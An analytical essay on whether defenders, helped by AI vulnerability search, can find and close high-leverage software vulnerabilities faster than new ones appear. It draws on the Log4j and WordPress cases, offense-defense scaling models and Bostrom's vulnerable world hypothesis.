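# Can the World's High-Leverage Vulnerabilities Be Found and Closed Faster Than Capable Agents Find New Ones?

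## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

A vulnerability is a property of a system that lets someone make it do what its owners or users did not intend. A lock that can be opened with a bent wire has one, and so does a web server that runs any code a stranger sends it. Most vulnerabilities matter little, but a few are high-leverage, meaning that exploiting them causes harm far out of proportion to the resources spent. These few are a problem for anyone who hopes to keep the world safe by keeping dangerous agents weak, whether those agents are criminals, governments or AI systems. Having only a small budget and a few computers limits the damage an agent can do, but much less so if the agent can exploit a high-leverage vulnerability.

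One response is to limit the agent further, by watching it or by taking away more of what it could use. Another is to list the high-leverage vulnerabilities and close them before anyone uses them. This second response works against every agent at once, including those nobody is watching, but only if defenders can close nearly all the vulnerabilities on the list, and do so faster than the list grows.

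A vulnerability that exposes many websites can cost little to find. In a case from July 2026, Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, found a way to take over websites that run WordPress, the software behind roughly a third of the web. The company's own account, *wp2shell* (2026), reports that the discovery took about $25 of computing and ten hours with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The $25 doesn't account for Kues's skill in choosing where to point the model and checking its output. Exploiting the flaw took even less effort. According to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), a university security centre's report, an attacker needed only to send an anonymous request to a standard installation, without a password or a careless user. Searchlight Cyber's figure of hundreds of millions of affected websites is rough, since full takeover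 worked only on two recent release lines, but even a small fraction of it would be a large number of websites.

### One vulnerability, from introduction to repair

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, identifies six events in the life of a software vulnerability: introduction, discovery, private exploitation by the finder or a few associates, disclosure, public exploitation, and the release of a fix. These events can happen in a different order. A flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record their activity, went through all six. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, gives the dates in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

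In July 2013 an outside contributor submitted code for a feature that let Log4j look up data through a Java directory service. The volunteers who maintain Log4j reviewed the code and accepted it on 18 July. The feature did not guard against lookups that led to an attacker's server. Anyone who could get text into the log, say by typing it into a form, could use that text to make Log4j fetch code from their own server and run it.

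For the next eight years the flaw belonged to the latent stock, which is the set of vulnerabilities in a system at a given time that defenders have not found. It was also a zero-day, a software vulnerability not yet known to those who could fix it. The two terms mean nearly the same thing, but a flaw that a defender has found and not yet reported to the maintainers is still a zero-day and no longer part of the latent stock.

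On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that maintains Log4j, a description of the flaw and a demonstration exploit. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. From then on the flaw was part of the backlog, the vulnerabilities that defenders know about but have not yet closed.

The earliest exploitation the Board could trace began on 1 December, and the company that observed it thought someone was testing the engineer's own exploit. Apache developed its fix in public and tagged a release candidate on 6 December. Three days later, a Chinese security company posted a redacted screenshot of an exploit on WeChat. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose, but could not verify, that the company had worked out the flaw from the release candidate. Apache brought the official release forward to 10 December,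 and within days the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. Researchers then examined Log4j closely and found more flaws, and Apache released three more fixed versions by 28 December.

Rescorla's list stops at the release of a fix, but much of the trouble with Log4j came afterwards. Closing a vulnerability means making it unusable wherever it exists, so a fix must be installed as well as released. There was no list of the products that contained Log4j, so organisations had to search their own systems before they could repair them. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on the work. The Board called the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to survive for perhaps a decade or longer. That forecast has held up so far. Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* (2025) reports data from the software company Sonatype showing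 that 13% of about 300 million Log4j downloads that year were versions with the flaw. This figure doesn't measure how many machines an attacker could take over, since a downloaded copy may not end up on an exposed server, but it shows that developers were still downloading flawed versions four years after the fix.

Closure can go faster, as it did when WordPress forced an automatic update onto affected sites in July 2026. According to measurements by the security company Wiz, reported in Expert Insights' *WordPress Force-Pushes Fix For WP2Shell*, 60% of organisations running WordPress had at least one vulnerable installation at disclosure, and that share roughly halved within 24 hours. Attackers had needed about 90 minutes. The remaining half is harder to reach. At universities, according to UT Austin RSOC, people set up sites for a laboratory or a conference and then graduate, and the server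 stays on without appearing in anyone's inventory.

A vulnerability can also wait in the backlog because nobody has agreed on a fix. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language that most websites use, released emergency repairs for two critical flaws. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of them first came up in an outside audit in 2024. Each possible repair risked breaking something else, the few engineers who understood that part of the code had other duties, and no one knew how to use the flaw to take control of a server. Work stalled and restarted for months, until a review by AI companies in August 2026 raised the alarm. Word then leaked before the release. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), by OffSeq, a company that runs decoy servers, dates the first request resembling an attack to about sixteen hours before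 the patch.

In the PHP case, the maintainers had the flaw on their list but did not know that it was high-leverage. A flaw's leverage often becomes clear only when someone builds an exploit, so defenders who rank their backlog by apparent danger will sometimes rank it wrongly.

The last term is the introduction rate, which is how fast new vulnerabilities enter the stock through new code, new technology or changed use. The Log4j flaw arrived with a convenience feature that a user had requested. The WordPress flaws are more awkward for defenders because keeping up to date exposed sites to them. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) lists no release before 6.8 as affected, although older releases have known flaws of their own.

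### Four questions that people run together

Someone who argues that vulnerabilities are finite and someone who replies that there will always be another one may both be right, because they are often answering different questions. There are at least four:

1. Is the stock finite at a given moment? For a single release of a single program it is hard to see how it could not be, and Rescorla treats each release as shipping with a fixed number.
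2. Can searchers find all of it? The point at which defenders have found nearly all the vulnerabilities in a system is saturation. Reaching it takes dense search, which covers a large share of the places where vulnerabilities could be. Sparse search covers a small share and can come back empty-handed from a system full of flaws.
3. Can defenders close what searchers find?
4. Do new vulnerabilities arrive more slowly than defenders close old ones?

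A yes to the first question does not imply a yes to the others, as an invented example shows. Suppose a program ships with 100 vulnerabilities. Over a year, searchers find 80 of them. The other 20 belong to a kind that no one has thought to look for. (A kind is a family of vulnerabilities with a common cause, such as memory-handling errors.) The maintainers write fixes for 60 of the 80, and 45 of those fixes reach every machine. The next release still contains the unfixed vulnerabilities, along with 50 new ones.

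| | Latent stock | Backlog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program ships | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Searchers find 80 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Defenders close 45 | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| The next release adds 50 | 70 | 35 | 105 |

The stock was finite at every step and searchers found four-fifths of it, but there were still more vulnerabilities at the end of the year than at the start. If the new release had added 30, the total would have ended at 85. Finding a vulnerability moves it from the latent stock to the backlog without changing the total. The total falls only when vulnerabilities are closed and rises only when new ones are introduced.

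The arithmetic is too simple in two ways. It counts all vulnerabilities equally, though the 105 at the end might include fewer high-leverage ones than the 100 at the start. It also leaves out the attackers. Defenders do not need to close every flaw if attackers cannot find the rest. But Rescorla cites a theoretical argument by Ross Anderson that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours the attacker, who needs to find only one, while the defender must find them all. How much closing a particular flaw helps depends on how often a second party independently finds the same vulnerability, which is called rediscovery. If rediscovery is rare, attackers will mostly find flaws that defenders have not found or closed.

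### Why the evidence comes from software

Software is by far the best-measured case. Version histories can show the day a flaw entered the code. A public register gives each reported vulnerability a CVE number, which researchers can match to affected versions and dates. Package repositories count downloads of fixed and unfixed copies. Firewalls and decoy servers record the timing of attacks to the minute. Wordfence, for example, recorded the first probe for the WordPress flaws at 23:29 UTC on the day of the patch.

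The records are still incomplete. They cover only flaws that people have found and reported, so they omit the latent stock, and Rescorla warns that a study cannot count flaws that remain undiscovered when it ends. They also document harm poorly. The Cyber Safety Review Board found no authoritative source on how widely attackers had used the Log4j flaw, and its conclusion that exploitation ran below many experts' predictions rests on partial, voluntary reports. Assessors also sometimes disagree on severity, which makes high-leverage cases harder to identify. For one of the two WordPress flaws, UT Austin RSOC notes a score of 9.8 out of 10 from WordPress's side and 7.5 from analysts at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

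Software is also unusually easy to repair. Copying a finished fix costs almost nothing, and defenders can attack a test copy of a program without hurting anyone. Neither is true of a power station or a human population. Even in computing, some fixes are hard to distribute. In his CSO essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), Bruce Schneier notes that many internet-connected devices have no security team behind them and that some of these cannot be updated at all. He also expects that as software improves, attackers will turn to deceiving users, stealing their credentials, and exploiting loopholes that a system permits but its designers did not foresee. Software vulnerabilities could then become scarce while total harm stayed the same, and counting software flaws would not reveal the remaining harm.

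### The campaigns of 2026 and the four views

In 2026 AI companies began to try the list-and-close approach on a large scale. On 7 April Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that the company rated above all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic withheld the model from general release. It gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search their own code and shared open-source code first. The project limits agents and removes weak points at the same time, but the limit is temporary by design. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which added about 150 organisations in June, predicted that many other developers would have comparable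 models within six to twelve months. OpenAI runs a parallel programme, Daybreak, which includes a campaign with the security firm Trail of Bits. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) introduced the campaign on 22 June. It pairs AI search with human reviewers who help open-source maintainers write the repairs. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a standing scheme of tiered access for security professionals.

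The companies running these campaigns do not hold a single theory of why they should work. Anthropic hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders", and in the same announcement places the bottleneck in verifying, disclosing and patching. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* sets up a fund that will also pay for making projects resistant to whole classes of attack. Each of these positions has its own defenders, and a fourth group doubts that the list has an end. The four views are:

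- The stock of vulnerabilities is finite, and sufficiently capable defenders can find and close nearly all of it.
- Greater capability keeps revealing vulnerabilities that weaker searchers could not have recognised, so the list keeps growing, a worry that Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis extends to technology as a whole.
- Searchers already find more than defenders can repair, so the speed of repair decides the race.
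- Defenders should rebuild systems so that whole kinds of vulnerability cannot occur, and need not list the individual cases.

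## The view that the stock is finite and defenders can exhaust it

The hope of exhausting attackers' supply of vulnerabilities is older than AI search. In 2014 Dan Geer, the security chief of In-Q-Tel, a venture capital company that serves US intelligence agencies, told the Black Hat conference that the US government should corner the market in vulnerabilities by paying ten times what anyone else offered. The government would then publish everything it bought and, in words reported by IT World Canada, "reduce to zero the inventory of cyber weapons that others have". Geer believed that exploitable flaws were scarce enough for this to work. Bruce Schneier thought they were plentiful, but that removing the many easy ones would still help a great deal. Spring (2023) quotes both in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* and thinks their positions are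 closer than they sound. Neither Geer nor Schneier could settle the question by searching, because there were too few skilled people to read most of the world's code.

### Mozilla's argument

AI models have made searching for vulnerabilities much cheaper. In April 2026, Mozilla had just fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found in its Firefox browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

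The argument starts with why defenders had not been winning. Browser makers had quietly given up on getting exploits to zero. They aimed instead to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those attackers would hesitate to use one up. A browser's attack surface, meaning all the places an attacker could try to break in, "isn't infinite, but it's large enough to be difficult to defend comprehensively". The tools of the time covered it unevenly. Fuzzing, which bombards a program with malformed inputs and watches for crashes, works well on some parts of the code and badly on others. The best human researchers can reason through the source code and find what fuzzers miss, but there are few of them and the work is slow.

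Machines could not find some flaws, and people could find them only with a great deal of work. Mozilla thinks this gap between what machines and people could find favoured attackers, because an attacker can put months of expert work into a single bug while the defender has to worry about all of them. A model that reads source code as well as the best researchers closes the gap. Mozilla says this erodes the attacker's long-term advantage "by making all discoveries cheap".

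Mozilla concludes that Firefox's defects are finite and that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all". Low discovery costs alone wouldn't guarantee this, but Mozilla has two reasons for expecting it. The first is that Mythos Preview had found no bug in Firefox that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and Mozilla had seen no category of bug that humans can find and the model can't. The second is that people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about whether it works correctly. Because it is "complex, but not arbitrarily complex", a good enough reader should be able to find its defects.

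The experience is weaker evidence than it seems, because a searcher of roughly human ability would report only flaws that humans can understand, whether or not others exist. The argument therefore depends mostly on modular design. Modular design does support it, but mainly by making each part easier to check, and some flaws come from the way parts combine. *Escaping Cantor's Find-Fix Cycle* (Momot, 2025) lists bad interactions between parts among the sources of vulnerabilities. Mozilla itself describes attackers who combine a bug in the code that draws web pages with another in the sandbox around it.

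In a footnote, Mozilla also makes its claim conditional on software staying comprehensible to people. If AI does more of the programming, codebases may outgrow human comprehension, and bugs could then become more complex at least as fast as searchers improve. Mozilla calls comprehensibility "an essential property to maintain", especially in browsers and operating systems.

### A model of two searches

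Attackers can also use search that takes little effort, so it isn't obvious why defenders should gain more from it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) answered this with a very simple model in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* N is the number of vulnerabilities in the defender's systems, and A and D are the attacker's and defender's search effort. One unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average. S is the number of zero-days the attacker ends up with, excluding vulnerabilities that both sides find, because the defender can fix those.

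The attacker finds A vulnerabilities, or all N of them if A is larger than N. This is min(N, A). The defender likewise finds min(N, D), and so misses a share of (N − min(N, D)) / N. If the two sides search independently, the defender can expect to have missed that same share of the attacker's finds. The expected number of zero-days is therefore:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With 100 vulnerabilities and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives:

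| Effort on each side | Attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Attacker's expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

When both efforts are 10, one more unit of attack yields 0.9 of a zero-day, because the defender has missed nine-tenths of what there is to find. One more unit of defence removes only 0.1, because the attacker has found only a tenth of the stock. At 90 these figures swap, because whatever one side finds next, the other has very likely found already. The turning point comes at 50, when each side has found half of the stock. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive. Rescorla's opposing result, that defenders' finds rarely deprive attackers of anything, fits the early part of the curve.

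The same formula gives the effort an attacker needs to expect one zero-day. If the defender has found 50 of the 100 vulnerabilities, the attacker needs two units. If the defender has found 90, the attacker needs ten, and if the defender has found 99, the attacker needs a hundred and must find every vulnerability. The defender's last few finds therefore matter far more than the first few. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go through the gap.

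The model rests on three simplifying assumptions:

- There is no correlation between the vulnerabilities that the attacker finds and those that the defender finds.
- Nobody introduces new vulnerabilities during the period.
- Each side's discoveries rise in proportion to its effort until there are none left.

Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed these assumptions and report that reasonable adjustments, such as diminishing returns on effort, leave the basic rise and fall in place. The numbers can change a lot, though. Suppose each unit of effort lands on one of the 100 vulnerabilities at random, including ones the same side has already found. With an effort of 100 each, both sides find about 63 vulnerabilities, and the attacker is left with about 23 zero-days, where the original model leaves none. Tripling both efforts still leaves about five, and the number keeps falling slowly with more effort but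 never quite reaches zero.

The defender benefits when both sides tend to find the same flaws. If each side independently finds 50 of the 100, about 25 will be found by both, and the attacker can still use the other 25 or so it found. If they use similar tools and have 40 in common, the attacker is left with only 10. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the flaws found by highly optimised tools might overlap more than those found by humans, which could conceivably offset the attacker's early gains.

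Measurements suggest that the correlation is real but far from complete. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran each of 24 combinations of AI model and agent software twice on one production codebase. When the same model ran twice, the flaws found in both runs made up 35% to 83% of the flaws found in either, depending on the model. If both runs find the same number of flaws, the second finds between about half and nine-tenths of what the first found. An attacker who repeated a defender's single run with the same model would usually still find something new. Results differed more between models, and 14.3% of the 265 confirmed flaws were each found by only one model.

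A test by the security company AISLE supports the same conclusion. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten small, cheap models the source files that contained 95 known vulnerabilities. On average, one pass found 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four passes. One pass by each of the four leading models found about 68 of the 95 flaws combined, slightly more than the 65 that the best model found alone in four passes. Defenders can therefore find more flaws by running several models several times, but attackers can do the same, and they may also choose to look where they know defenders haven't.

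### When the result generalises

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat software as a special case of a broader model, which also covers armies trying to break through a front line. In the broader model the attack surface consists of separate points, and each side's investment gives it some coverage of each point. OD-scaling follows if four conditions hold:

- Local defence superiority: at any point that the defender covers fully, the attacker achieves roughly nothing. For software, this means that a vulnerability known to both sides is no longer a zero-day.
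- Defensive saturation: above some level of investment, the defender covers every point fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, there is likely to be at least one point where the attacker's coverage is enough better than the defender's to achieve something.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole achieves roughly nothing if it fails at every point, and something that matters if it succeeds at even one.

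Gap exploitation and aggregative success mean that attackers have some success while investment is still modest. Once the defender reaches saturation, local defence superiority stops them at every point, and their overall success falls back to about zero. The four conditions are sufficient for this pattern but not necessary.

Missile defence is a case where the pattern probably fails. Picture a warship that relies on surface-to-air missiles to shoot down incoming ones. An incoming missile does no damage if an interceptor hits it, interceptors sometimes miss, and every missile that gets through counts. That covers every condition except saturation. Let P be the chance that an interceptor hits the missile it is aimed at, and Q the chance that a missile hits the ship if no interceptor stops it. With A incoming missiles and D interceptors shared equally among them, the expected number of hits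 on the ship is:

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose P is 0.8, Q is 0.5, and the ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile. Each missile then has a 4% chance of getting past both. Even if the defender has enough interceptors to keep firing two at every missile, the expected number of hits rises from 0.2 with ten missiles to 2 with a hundred and 20 with a thousand.

Saturation would save the ship if the ship could launch so many interceptors that nothing could get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would get in each other's way and destroy one another. They find saturation more plausible for swarms of defensive drones, which could hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, but they are far from certain about that.

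Software looks more promising than missiles in this respect, since finding one vulnerability doesn't make it harder to find another. Local defence superiority is less certain, however, because the model assumes that defenders close every flaw they find. Cunningham (2025) similarly distinguishes holes a defender can plug from holes a defender can only watch. Better search on both sides favours defenders if they can plug holes, because "we eventually run out of holes", but it favours attackers if defenders can only watch, because each new hole stretches their limited attention further. The optimistic half of the curve therefore depends on defenders closing the vulnerabilities they find.

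### From sparse search to dense search

Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve doesn't show where real defenders stand on it, but Chauvin offers a guess in a June 2026 essay, *Vulnerabilities and exploits*. Chauvin's account of the past matches the left-hand side of the curve. Both sides searched sparsely, because searching took skilled labour and there was far too much code to cover. Two small independent samples hardly overlap, so defenders rarely found the same vulnerabilities as attackers, who could keep most of theirs.

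Fuzzing changed this less than one might have expected. Someone has to set it up for each program, and Chauvin notes that it covers very little of the code in many critical projects on OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source software. It is also nearly useless on network protocols and for finding many kinds of vulnerability. AI search takes much less preparation, so defenders can apply it to almost everything, as Project Glasswing began to do. Chauvin thinks this makes dense search possible for the first time. In the limit, defenders would find every vulnerability and attackers would have no zero-days left.

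Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, together with any earlier models and tools that developers had already used, probably found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. Chauvin accepts, however, that others could reasonably expect each new generation of models to find more elaborate flaws.

Chauvin calls this figure "my best guess", and it is not based on a count. It rests on two arguments. One is that nobody had looked for vulnerabilities in most of these codebases before Mythos, which found thousands partly because the easy ones were still there. The other is that severe vulnerabilities tend to be superficial. Anyone who reads the right piece of code with security in mind can often spot the flaw easily, even if an exploit is very hard to write. Chauvin lists three likely exceptions: use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it;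 race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the exact timing of events; and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. Chauvin is least sure about the extent of the last exception.

The estimate leads to the prediction that no future model will ever find as many latent vulnerabilities as Mythos did. For the code Mythos reviewed, this requires only that it found more than half of them, so the prediction could be right even if 70–80% is too high. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports Project Glasswing's claim of more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. If those were 70–80% of the total, about 2,500 to 4,300 would still remain in the same code. Vulnerabilities in code that Mythos never reviewed, or that developers have written since, would add to that number.

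By Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, if there are 100 vulnerabilities and a defender has found the estimated 70 to 80 of them, an equally capable, independent attacker has 16 to 21 zero-days. That is down from the peak of 25, but still about twice the 9 that the attacker had when both sides searched sparsely. Defenders would have to find more than 90% of the vulnerabilities to be better off than they were under sparse search. The attacker would have fewer zero-days if the two sides' finds were correlated, and attackers may also be less capable than defenders. An attacker who can find only 20 of the 100 has 4 to 6 zero-days, which is a good argument for giving defenders a head start.

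The evidence on Chauvin's two arguments is mixed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which Chauvin co-wrote, could not determine how much of the jump in discoveries came from a better model and how much from spending more on the search. If earlier models could have found most of the same flaws, that would support the idea that severe flaws are easy to spot. *HoF-Bench* supports this idea up to a point, since a small model found 65 of the 95 flaws once it had the right files. But Simecek and colleagues also found that the median model recovered 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code and only 31% of those in C, the language of the infrastructure projects in their test. All 95 flaws came from AISLE's own AI searches, so the test leaves out any that AI search has yet to find.

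The data-transfer tool curl is a harder test, because it is one of the most heavily audited codebases in the world. Mythos Preview found a single low-severity vulnerability in it and reported four false positives. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos could. Later reports suggest that curl still had vulnerabilities left to find. On 12 June its lead maintainer, Stenberg (2026), wrote in *Daniel's week* that eighteen vulnerabilities were awaiting announcement and that he saw no reason to expect a slowdown. He then announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that the October release would fix twenty-two, including one "rather significant flaw".

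This shows that a search that finds almost nothing can be a poor sign of saturation, even when the searcher is very capable. It doesn't refute Chauvin, because the other twenty-one flaws in that release were less serious and the 70–80% figure is for severe vulnerabilities across many codebases. Gaynor points out in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that good fuzzers had already upset earlier beliefs about how many vulnerabilities existed, and that AI has now done so again.

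### From "finite" to "all of them"

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove that defenders can exhaust a finite stock of flaws if three conditions hold. In every round of testing, defenders must have at least a fixed chance, ε, of finding each remaining flaw. They must successfully repair whatever they find, and later changes must not undo the repairs. The paper is about attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but the mathematics applies to any finite set of flaws.

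Under these conditions, each flaw has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^t of surviving t rounds. The chance that at least one of N flaws survives is at most N(1 − ε)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. So defenders will eventually cover the whole set, in an expected time of at most N/ε rounds.

Finding every flaw can take many rounds. With 100 flaws and an ε of 5%, the theorem guarantees a 99% chance of having found them all after 185 rounds. With an ε of 0.1%, the same guarantee takes 9,211 rounds. If there is even one flaw that the search has no chance of finding, there is no guarantee. The result therefore depends much more on the assumption that every flaw is discoverable than on the number of flaws being finite. Mozilla's point about modular design is a reason to think that every flaw in Firefox has some chance of being found.

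For any particular set of searchers, ε can be very low. In *HoF-Bench*, ten models, tested with and without extra context, missed ten of the 95 flaws in all eighty runs. AISLE's own system had found all ten, so AI can find them, even though these models in this setup did not. A larger problem is that searchers don't know how many flaws they have missed. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, the best configuration found 60.4% of the 265 confirmed flaws over two runs. But those 265 are only the flaws that the 24 configurations found between them. If there are others, the true coverage is lower, by an amount that can't be determined from the study's data.

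The other weak point is that N does not stay fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe recognised this when they wrote that the picture would decisively favour defence if tools let defenders find large majorities of their vulnerabilities and outpace the introduction of new ones. But their model has only one round, so it cannot represent new vulnerabilities being introduced while defenders find existing ones.

Suppose developers introduce 50 new vulnerabilities at the start of each year, and defenders find and close 80% of all those present by the end of the year. The total eventually settles at about 62 at the start of each year and 12 at the end. If defenders close 95% instead, the year ends with two or three but still starts with more than 50. Searching code before release lowers the starting total much more. If it catches 80% of the new vulnerabilities, only ten arrive each year, and the total falls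 from about 12 to 2 over the year even if defenders still close only 80%. Chauvin expects searching before release to strengthen the defender's advantage further, and Anthropic is optimistic about the long run partly because it expects defenders to fix bugs before new code ships.

Majumdar and Chavan prove a similar result for an attack surface that keeps growing. Defenders can eventually cover each flaw and still have some flaw uncovered at every moment, just as a shop can eventually serve each customer without ever being empty.

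*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models vulnerabilities as a queue in which attackers' activity grows over time. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if that activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. Otherwise, the few vulnerabilities that wait unusually long for discovery or a patch attract so many exploits that the expected number is infinite. A numerical example shows that scaling up the AI capabilities of attackers and defenders by the same factor does not necessarily preserve security. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, by contrast, large enough equal increases always leave the attacker with no vulnerabilities.

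The case that defenders can exhaust the stock is therefore much stronger for some software than for software in general. *vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016), a post on the Errata Security blog, argued a decade before Mythos that intensive research can secure particular programs, such as the Chrome browser or the encryption library OpenSSL, because each contains few vulnerabilities. But the world has an enormous amount of other code, which changes fast. Mozilla's caveat applies more strongly to this other code, since code that outgrows human comprehension could have more vulnerabilities and make each one harder to find.

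## The view that greater capability keeps revealing new vulnerabilities

Defenders can exhaust a finite stock of vulnerabilities only if their search has some chance of finding each one. There are two reasons to doubt that it does. A list of vulnerabilities reflects what its authors knew how to look for, so more capable searchers may recognise flaws that the authors missed. A new technology may also turn something harmless into a weak point. If this keeps happening, defenders could close every vulnerability on their list without getting any closer to exhausting the stock.

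The list of known vulnerabilities grows both when new technology creates them and when new knowledge reveals ones that have existed for years, so people easily confuse the two. The best-known argument, Nick Bostrom's, is mostly about technology creating new vulnerabilities.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they can't un-invent anything. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

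The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that continued technological development will at some point give humanity capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

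The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. It has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

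Bostrom applies the word "vulnerability" to a whole civilisation and distinguishes four types:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and its users cause devastation by accident | A physics experiment turns the planet into strange matter |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will bring it about | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials |
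| 2a | Powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it | Whichever nuclear power strikes first escapes retaliation |
| 2b | Very many actors have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up to devastation | Global warming is several times worse than it really is |

Type 1 is closest to a high-leverage vulnerability. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had taken only an electric current, a metal object and two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. In Bostrom's scenario, an expert listing London's weak points in 1932 would not have included its residents' access to glass and batteries, however long the search went on, because nobody yet knew the physics that made those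 materials dangerous.

Listing the vulnerability would not have closed it either, because even if governments had banned glass production and confiscated window panes, pieces of glass would have lain scattered across the landscape for a long time. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when someone discovers the dangerous technique. It closes when protective technology makes the damage reasonably cheap to prevent, or when people lose the ability to cause it. Otherwise, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Bostrom thinks that targeted measures, such as restricting access to certain materials, can protect against only some black balls. The paper's general remedies are far more intensive policing and much stronger global governance. Both limit what agents can do, because Bostrom does not expect anyone to be able to remove every weak point in advance.

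Even experts examining a specific danger can miss it if their model leaves something out. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only lithium-6, one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb, would contribute. Lithium-7 contributed more, and the yield was 15 megatons. During the Second World War, scientists had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in the atmospheric one.

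### Objections to Bostrom

Most of the published criticism concerns the remedies. The journalist Kelsey Piper doubted that universal surveillance would work as well as Bostrom hopes, since it would do nothing about selective enforcement or laws against legitimate conduct. The economist Robin Hanson worried that stronger global governance would give the world a single point of failure and weaken competition between political systems. These objections to the policies are serious, but the hypothesis could be true even if every available remedy were bad. Bostrom mostly leaves the remedies' downsides out of the paper and warns readers not to infer that they are small.

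Surveillance might also radicalise people and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual, but an argument Bostrom makes for another purpose suggests that this would raise the risk only modestly. Nobody knows whether a future black-ball technology would let one person kill a million people or a billion, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is uncertain over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing attackers changes it by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six orders of magnitude, halving the number lowers the risk by 5% to 10%, which is the range Bostrom gives. By the same reasoning, doubling the number would raise the risk by a similar amount.

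Another objection is that inventions also close vulnerabilities. The original urn doesn't capture this, because each ball's colour is fixed regardless of which balls were drawn before it. Bostrom accepts that the order of invention matters and recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. To allow for this, Bostrom adds textures to the balls, which give clues to their colours, and strings that tie some balls to others. But if a destructive technology would keep its advantage even after all the protective ones exist, a better order only delays the danger.

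Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. Its most useful part for the race between defenders and attackers is its explanation of why no list of vulnerabilities can be complete in advance. It does not show that the list is endless. The hypothesis would be true if the urn held exactly one black ball, or if defenders had closed every flaw in their software and then met a single invention they had no defence against.

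### Rowhammer and Spectre

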